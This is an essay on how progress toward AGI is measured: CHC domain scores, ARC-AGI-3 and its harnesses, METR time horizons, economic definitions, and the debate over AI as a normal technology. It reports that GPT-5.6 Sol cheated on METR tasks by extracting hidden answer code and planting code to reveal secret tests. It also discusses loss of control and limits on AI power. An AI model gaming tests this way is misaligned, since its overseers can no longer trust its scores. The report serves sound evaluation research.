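Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses the 2025 scores. Newer systems have probably improved in several domains. For example, an agent that can read a screen and click on the right field should get more than GPT-5's 4 points for vision. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and they may well have been right.

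### When strong domains can't offset weak ones

Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage. The speed score adds 9 points to the total, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

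Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the domain scores but combines them differently. He uses the generalised mean:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is the score in domain i as a fraction of human level, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more.

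Suppose one system scores 100% in one domain and 0% in another, while a second system scores 50% in both. The second system's overall score is 50% at every value of p. The first system's overall score is 50% at p = 1 and 25% at p = 0.5. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, so the first system's zero in one domain makes its overall score 0%.

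Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls this average the area under the curve.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total, but this makes little difference. The published scores give about 23%.

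Most of the fall comes from domains where the models score zero. GPT-5 has one and GPT-4 has four. A zero in any domain makes the result zero at every p of 0 or below, which is half the range. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's 16% at p = 0 depends on that substitution, and using one billionth instead would halve it. Its average over the whole range is less sensitive to the substitution, and is about 22% without it.

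A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would get 90% if the domain scores were added, but only about 38% by Fourati's measure. The lower score may be fair for a machine that forgets everything. But a deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing, so the same formula would give her at most about 38%, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another and that extreme imbalance usually comes with impairment. This is a good argument for memory, because so much other learning relies on it, but a poor one for hearing. A rule that disqualifies a system for scoring zero in certain abilities therefore needs a separate reason for each of them.

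Fourati's measure also depends heavily on how researchers divide up the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that an older version of CHC theory combined long-term storage and retrieval in one factor. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done that and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for long-term memory instead of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval. Its ordinary average would rise slightly, to 61%, but its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to about 54%.

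As outside support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance. Another setting of GPT-5 scored only about 10% on the same puzzles.

### Whether human categories fit a machine

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using psychologists' definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues use that definition because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also hope that testing narrow abilities separately will reveal when a machine is using another strength to make up for a missing ability.

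CHC theory may leave out abilities that everyone shares, and a machine could lack those abilities. The theory is based on differences between people, and factor analysis can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others. If every adult could do something equally well, scores wouldn't vary and no factor would appear.

A machine may also have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Someone who is excellent at mathematics can normally remember what she did yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. A short test can indicate a wider ability in people because the two are correlated, but the same test may mislead when a machine takes it. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check the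 construct validity of traditional intelligence tests before applying them to computers.

CHC theory is still useful as a checklist because it stops evaluators from testing only what models do well, but it can't show that the checklist is complete. One summary of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

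*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from Google DeepMind, would score each faculty separately instead of giving a single total. It has its own list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. A system has a significant weakness if it falls below the median on any faculty. If it is above the median on all ten, it matches at least half the sample on every faculty.

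This removes the need for weights and would make a gap in memory obvious. But Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems. They say that large gaps remain in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. They also expect machines to develop abilities that aren't on any list of human abilities. Some machines already perceive the world through LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers.

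*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is to name a population and test a sample of it. But the choice of population still affects the verdict, because the median adult with a secondary education is easier to beat than the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues also set a demanding standard, since they say 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every domain, not merely someone with a degree.

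### Whether outside memory and tools count

A company can paste an entire codebase into a model's input instead of having the model learn it, or connect the model to a search engine so that it doesn't need to recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make a system seem more general than it is. Long inputs take a lot of computation, and they become unworkable when a task builds up days or weeks of context. They also think that looking up facts can't replace a memory of one's own experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

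Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and testing the bare model reveals little about what users get. They acknowledge that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A question about a historical event also no longer tests memory if the system can look up the answer. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

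If the system being classified is an agent, excluding its notes seems arbitrary, since people keep diaries and shopping lists. An agent that saves notes could answer some of the sample questions for memory storage, such as what is on the user's grocery list. It might struggle with others, such as applying a user's corrections consistently over a long period without a reminder. A grader could reasonably give it partial credit. The storage mark is one of the most debatable in the table, and it has the most influence on Fourati's stricter measure. Changing it from zero to even 1% would raise GPT-5 from 23% to about 36% on that measure, but would add only a tenth of a point to the ordinary total.

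### Who sets the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain 10% to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Some of their choices look odd. For example, planning and moving a mouse pointer are worth one point each, though the sample task for planning is to plan a 14-day trip through three European cities with restrictions on flights and dates, and the sample task for moving a pointer is to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds.

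Doubling the weight of any one domain would leave GPT-5's total between 52% and 61%. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The totals are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is more general than GPT-4. They are much weaker evidence about how far GPT-5 is from AGI, because a different list of domains, comparison group or rule for combining scores would change the measured distance.

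### Economic definitions

Another approach is to set the weights by economic value. When Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, his definition included being usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

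To apply that definition, an evaluator would need a list of the tasks that people do for pay, with a value for each, such as the hours people spend on it multiplied by their wages. The evaluator would then have the system do a sample of each task without human help and compare its work with that of people in the job. The evaluator would also have to decide whether outperforming them means better work, cheaper work or both. The system would meet the definition if the tasks on which it outperformed people made up more than half of the total value.

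If physical work counts, a system that can't control a body could fail however well it does everything else, because it can't do a large share of the economy's work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Prices cause a less obvious problem, because successful automation changes them. Suppose office work accounts for $60 of every $100 of paid work, and a system outperforms people at all of it and at nothing else. It scores 60% and counts as AGI. If competition from AI then cuts the price of office work by two-thirds, that work is worth $20 out of a new total of $60. The system then scores 33% and no longer qualifies, although its abilities haven't changed. Evaluators could use prices from a fixed base year to avoid this, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify one.

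Some economic tests use a single sum of money instead of a survey of work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Like Huang's standard of creating a $1 billion company, this tests long and complicated work in real conditions. Morris and colleagues consider Suleyman's test narrower than OpenAI's definition and worry about rewarding a machine for profit alone. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered an even simpler standard, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

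Economic value can also miss abilities that belong to general intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence sometimes earn money, but Morris and colleagues doubt that prices capture everything these abilities contribute. A system might also be able to do valuable work without ever doing it, because the law reserves the job for people or customers don't want a machine to do it. Morris and colleagues would still count the ability, since they think a demonstration should be enough to establish AGI. An evaluator who follows them needs controlled samples of work rather than figures for revenue, jobs or output, which also reflect laws, prices and people's willingness to use the system.

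## Tests of unfamiliar and long tasks

A model can pass an exam because the questions, or many like them, were in its training data. Two groups have tried to avoid this problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designs puzzles that nobody has seen before and measures how efficiently a system solves them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours, and measures how long a task they can finish. Both tests show very rapid progress, but the same model can get very different results on either test depending on how the evaluators set it up.

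### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000. They would score the same on a test at the end, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

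The puzzles were new, but developers could still train models on the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model had clearly seen a lot of ARC data, which makes its score weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems, though this doesn't show that it already had the answers.

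### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. It has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less.

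The score for a level compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where people need 10 therefore gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15.

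Suppose a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as they do on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes levels 4 and 5. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%. Its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15 = 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The foundation also limits how much a system can gain by beating people, then averages the scores for all the games.

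The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people can solve each one. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished. The average person scores lower than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but this one is plausible because testers get no credit for a level they give up on and little credit for one they solve slowly.

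At launch, every frontier model scored far below that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%.

### What the harness changes

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished commercial video games. Its researchers found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that record when it grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

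When the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests, which the foundation can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on 55 private games:

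| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%, because both scores came from the standard harness. News reports widely used Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site made this mistake in its launch coverage. Even so, the improvement from Sol to Astra is huge.

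The gain from 62.7% to 99.9% may reflect Astra's real ability. The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses that people build for particular games. In one of its trials, the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, presumably because the harness supplied a strategy that suited only the first. The adapter supplies memory rather than game strategies, and OpenAI says it uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The foundation believes that a future AGI should cope with the standard harness anyway, but the 99.9% is more relevant to someone classifying the agent that OpenAI sells rather than the bare model.

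With the adapter, the test is also saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate better systems from worse ones. Astra gets at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. So OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true only with OpenAI's own memory features switched on.

### What a high score on the puzzles means

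The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even on games the machines could finish. Astra, running at maximum effort with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the system learned the rules of the games from less experience than people needed.

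If efficiency included money as well as actions, Astra would still be well behind the human testers. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 per game they attempted.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover only a narrow part of that. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike managing a team or running a business. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out much else.

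This is another problem of construct validity, and how serious it is depends on the system being tested. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's annual ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline, according to results released in December. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, so the two scores don't show which system plays better. Contestants can design their software specifically for these puzzles, and a high score then reflects the designers' ability as much as the software's. The same score is stronger evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that also writes code and drafts reports, provided its developer didn't train it heavily on similar games.

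Faisal also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, scored 100% with the adapter. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9%, so the improvement is almost useless for judging how much better the new model is.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, a measure with no maximum score. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

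METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

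p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4, as task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1. The 80% horizon is one hour, and the 50% horizon is four hours, where the odds are even. METR estimates h and β from more than 200 tasks by choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

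In January, METR (2026) published these estimates with an enlarged set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
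| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is less certain, because it was 109 days with the old set of tasks.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, and put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. The gap matters for delegating work because a person has to check everything if half of it may be wrong. One of the measure's main designers, writing for METR (2026), says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. He thinks a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which is more than METR has in total.

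The 80% horizon also comes from a fitted curve, and fitting a curve can lower the headline number, the 50% horizon, when a model improves. In an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

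### Why long horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning about horizons above 16 hours. The main reason for the warning is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. If a model passes most of these long tasks, there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and the shape of the fitted curve.

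A few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because those tasks included a few machine-learning problems on which the model excelled. Training on the public versions could explain these results, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't done so, and METR thinks they are probably genuine.

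The human times are also uncertain. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that about a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too long, which probably makes the best models look better than they are.

These problems distort individual values more than the trend. If METR overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every model's horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. A mistake that affects only the longest tasks is more serious. Only recent models can do those tasks, so the mistake would make progress seem faster or slower than it was.

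The horizon has its own problem of construct validity, because METR measures it on self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is what a new freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day and a half of anybody's work. Models also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Horizons can differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer.

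### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, a problem that more tasks wouldn't have solved. In June, METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model tested in the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check.

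METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's behaviour is identical in every row, but the longest estimate is at least 23 times the shortest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who needs software that works and not just software that passes the tests. But this may underestimate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at passing by any means. That includes finding holes in a test, which is a worrying skill but not the one the time horizon should measure. Leaving out the attempts that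 involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than a year.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead concluded from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says they didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

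### Other proposed tests of AGI

A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society compared it with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test and considerable gaps in the evidence. The only evidence came from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. Evaluators hadn't directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence either.

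Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus pointed to them when he rejected Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. Seven of the tasks are to follow the plot of a new film, understand a new novel, master almost any new video game within hours, write biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

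Astra's record relates to at least two of these tasks. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to playing new video games, and it formalised the Navier–Stokes proof that another OpenAI model produced. Neither is enough for a pass, because the tasks require playing almost any game and formalising arbitrary proofs. Eight successes must also include at least one of the three prize-calibre tasks, which hardly any human could manage. Passing the test would therefore be strong evidence of human-level intelligence, but failing it is weak evidence against, since a system could match most people at nearly all mental work and still fail.

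Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. This test has the opposite problem, since almost any adult can pass it but a model needs a robot even to try. The METR researcher puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's real-world coffee-making horizon at about two minutes. This result counts against the model only if general intelligence includes physical skill.

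AI models still have room to improve on tests based on professional assignments. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figure of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step office-style work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI claims a gain of 5.2 points on that test for November's GPT-6.2 Astra. On another test, in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says the new model got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, but a manager who didn't know in advance which questions those were would still have to check its answers.

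## The argument that AI is an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that how fast AI changes the world depends more on obstacles to using it than on what the models can do. For example, if a manager has to check every answer, a model saves her less work than she would expect from its test score. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limits. They expect the whole process to take decades.

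"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. It presents slow change as the median outcome, without putting a probability on it.

### From a method to its effects

Narayanan's slides match each stage with a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
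| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | Companies build applications on the method | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
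| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Many people have to agree on the changes | Economic indicators |

Medical diagnosis shows how the stages work. Suppose a hospital wants software that recognises sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before doctors do. The method is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in old patient records instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor think research into such methods is slower than it looks. The field neglected neural networks for decades and has relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the past ten years. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so slow research is the least important of their speed limits.

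The next stage is product development. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a sepsis tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. These prescriptions predict sepsis very well in old records because doctors use antibiotics to treat it. But a warning is useful only before the doctor has acted, when the tool has no prescription to use.

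Early adoption depends on individual doctors. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most used AI, but this included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Adaptation would take longest. To rely on the software, a hospital would have to decide who responds to an alert and who is liable when a doctor ignores one. It would also have to satisfy medical device regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training.

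Radiology is harder to interpret. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any particular ability, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The case is good evidence that software can read scans well without replacing radiologists, but much weaker evidence about which speed limit is responsible.

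### Why better models don't remove the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models can make some applications easier to build. Machine learning removed the need to write rules for each task, and large language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't see this trend where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the task. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took over two decades because each version had to be safe enough to drive on real roads before it could collect the data for the next. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates two sources of delay in this loop, the wait for data and people's possible reluctance to be test subjects.

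Other limits come from the parts of a process that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a patient waits ten days for a diagnosis, nine for appointments and laboratory results and one for a doctor to interpret the findings. A perfect model that interprets them instantly cuts the wait to nine days, and no further improvement in the model will shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they repeatedly find this pattern. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that software can speed up, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints.

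If the limits on AI's impact lie outside the model, the quality of any one model, including Astra, isn't evidence for or against the thesis that AI is an ordinary technology. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor objected when people who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 warmed to the thesis.

The most detailed criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, though the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can use a sepsis tool, whereas a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical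 decisions. The 12% figure above is so much lower that the two surveys probably measured different things. Even the higher figure would show only that individuals can start using AI without their institutions, not that the institutions have changed.

Their more serious argument concerns AI companies, which are skilled users of AI, face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately. The slow stages therefore barely apply to them. Alexander and his colleagues expect this to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. Alexander's group thinks a superintelligent system could remove some of them anyway, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

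Much depends on how far a company can get without trials in the outside world. *Lab vs. Life*, an independent analysis, says one of the thesis's main assumptions is that what held for self-driving cars will hold in many other fields. Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars took reflect how inefficiently the software learned. That is a fair point, although teenagers already have years of experience of moving around in the world. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give them some support, since it learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. But a game can be restarted after a mistake, and even a model that needed only 20 patients to learn a treatment would have to wait to see whether they recovered.

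### Why they reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think mice, people and machines cannot coherently be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and they prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system could be more intelligent than those people.

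A more coherent definition would be a system that vastly outperforms such people at most real tasks. They think such a system is impossible because few tasks leave enough room for improvement. In chess, people can't calculate fast enough, so a computer can far outperform them. In medical research, the obstacle is missing knowledge, which someone has to obtain by experiment. In other areas, including forecasting and persuasion, they think trained people already perform close to the limit set by chance.

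Alexander's group answers the first argument with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and others, which concludes by the same reasoning that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has several dimensions, and it's unclear whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet is bigger than both. This answers the charge of incoherence well, because a scale can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. It doesn't show that a system so far ahead of people is possible. On that point, AI Futures Project argues that there is no reason to put the limit at the level of today's best people, since better methods have repeatedly raised that level. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the level rises, but say that AI will raise it for people as well.

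The flaw in comparing AI with people who use AI is that AI could surpass people at every task without ever counting as superintelligent. In chess, the argument's own example, a person on a team with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. The team then plays as well as the computer, so the computer isn't "more intelligent" than the team, even though the person contributes nothing. Whether people still contribute matters more for their jobs and for their control over the system, and researchers can measure it by having the AI do a task alone and then with a person.

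### Why they expect people to stay in control

People who fear losing control of AI expect more capable systems to gain more power and then act against people's interests. Those who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent systems from gaining this power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a system's aims match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting the power itself, by restricting what even a very capable system can do.

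A hospital that uses software to recommend drug doses could limit the software to the current patient's records, block any dose above a set maximum, send unusual cases to a doctor and keep every order reversible until a nurse gives the drug. Engineers already use controls like these in other software. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

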